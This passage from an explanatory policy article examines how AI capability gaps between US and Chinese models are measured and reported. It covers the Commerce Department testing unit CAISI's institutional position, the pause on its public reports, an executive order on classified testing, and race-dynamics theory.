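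percentage gap = 100 × lag in months × leaders' monthly gain ÷ leader's score

Suppose the best model scores 90 on an easy test and the leading models improve by half a point a month. A model six months behind scores 87, which is 3.3% lower. On a harder test, the best model scores 80 and the leading models improve by five points a month, so a model six months behind scores 50, which is 37.5% lower. A newspaper could truthfully report the same lag as either percentage, or a government could report it as six months.

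CAISI's report on V4 shows the same effect. V4 scored 6% lower than GPT-5.5 on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond and 44% lower on the programming tasks of PortBench. An average over many easy tests will make the gap look small. Even the 6% difference understates the gap on GPQA-Diamond, where V4 got ten questions in a hundred wrong and GPT-5.5 got four.

Percentages from different organisations are hard to compare. China Daily also cited Stanford's AI Index, which had found a gap of 2.7% in March. That was smaller than Bloomberg's record low of around 3% seven months later, yet Bloomberg's figure for early 2026 was about 15%. The two organisations were evidently measuring different things, so the 3% gap is a record low only within Bloomberg's series.

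### CAISI's place in government

American officials have more influence over CAISI's reports than over a Stanford index. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose mission is economic growth. When Lutnick renamed the unit in 2025, he said it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). It kept testing models, though many people had expected it to turn from safety to promotion (Axios, 2026, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

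CAISI is also the industry's main contact in the federal government and manages voluntary testing agreements with American developers. Anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model, but CAISI needs a company's cooperation to test an unreleased American one. CAISI would therefore lose little by publishing a harsh report on Z.ai, but OpenAI could respond to one by withholding access to its unreleased models.

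CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Quartz (2026). ANSI (2026) reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over temporarily and was still doing both jobs in September.

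In June, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. The pause was to last while the government carried out Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed on 2 June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story.

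The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), moved an important part of the testing elsewhere. It requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking skill. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners. The Commerce Department, through NIST, has only a consulting role.

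A classified score is hard to use in an advertisement and hard for outsiders to check. If an official summarised it selectively, outsiders would have no published report to compare with his summary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that developers could decline to take part, which would leave gaps in what the government knows.

In a letter on 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and praised CAISI for showing "in a public fashion" how Chinese models compare with American ones. He said its work on DeepSeek helped businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". His defence relied largely on results that favoured American companies, so much of it would not apply to a report that embarrassed an American developer.

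CAISI published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 within weeks of the letter, then those of two other Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. But the public learned what CAISI thought of Fable 5's safeguards from Anthropic's announcement. If officials lifted the pause only for foreign models, readers would see CAISI's evidence of weaknesses in Chinese models and hear about weaknesses in American models from the companies that make them.

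Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that monitors the Chinese Communist Party, complained in August that CAISI no longer published results on propaganda and censorship, which it was instructed to study under Trump's AI Action Plan. Khanna (2026) cited estimates that China was only three to six months behind as a reason to do more of this testing and to appoint a permanent director. A month earlier, Sacks had used a short US lead to argue against government controls.

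CAISI's small budget limits its independence too. It has about $15 million this year, and UK AISI has almost six times as much, according to Transformer. Some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State, because promoting commerce can conflict with checking safety. A national security department would have its own reasons to emphasise a Chinese threat.

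### Did the evaluations change policy?

Sacks's advice stayed the same when Kimi K3 appeared and the evaluation numbers changed, which suggests the numbers hadn't influenced it. The US government also did little with CAISI's early findings. It had put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on a trade blacklist before CAISI published any of these reports. CNAS found that, by June 2026, the government had taken no action against any other Chinese AI developer.

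The order that took Fable 5 offline is further evidence that CAISI had little influence. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities, but Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little effect on the decision. The outcome depended on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

Executive Order 14409 is the best example of evidence about a model's abilities changing policy. The release of Mythos partly motivated the order, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), and the order led the government to set up a new testing process. Officials were responding to the danger of an American model rather than to a Chinese model's ranking.

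Concern about competition may have weakened the same order. The Brennan Center reports that Trump rejected a draft with a 90-day review period because he worried that it would stifle innovation, and Sacks dropped his opposition once the period was shortened to 30 days. In the final text, Trump credits America's lead partly to its refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". It's plausible that fear of losing the lead cut the government's testing time by 60 days, but no published account connects the change to a particular estimate of China's lag.

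CAISI's warnings haven't visibly put customers off either. A year after its first DeepSeek report, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter and a Z.ai model was third, according to China Daily. Chinese models might have been even more popular without the warnings, and OpenRouter's users probably care more about price than banks or hospitals do.

Researchers have studied the effect of race narratives mostly through theory. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race could itself encourage developers to cut corners on safety, even if no real race existed. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman mathematically modeled teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on safety. A team that knows its rival is close has more reason to take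 risks than one that knows it is far ahead. Overall, the danger increases as the teams learn more about one another's abilities.

By that reasoning, even an accurate estimate of the lag could do harm if it showed a close race. But the model assumes that finishing first matters enormously, and real developers can already learn a lot by trying their rivals' products. Nobody has shown that a CAISI report made a developer work faster or test less.

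Better information did not stop the Cold War arms race. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers for long-range missiles, fewer than the United States had. The United States continued its build-up anyway, and had 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967.
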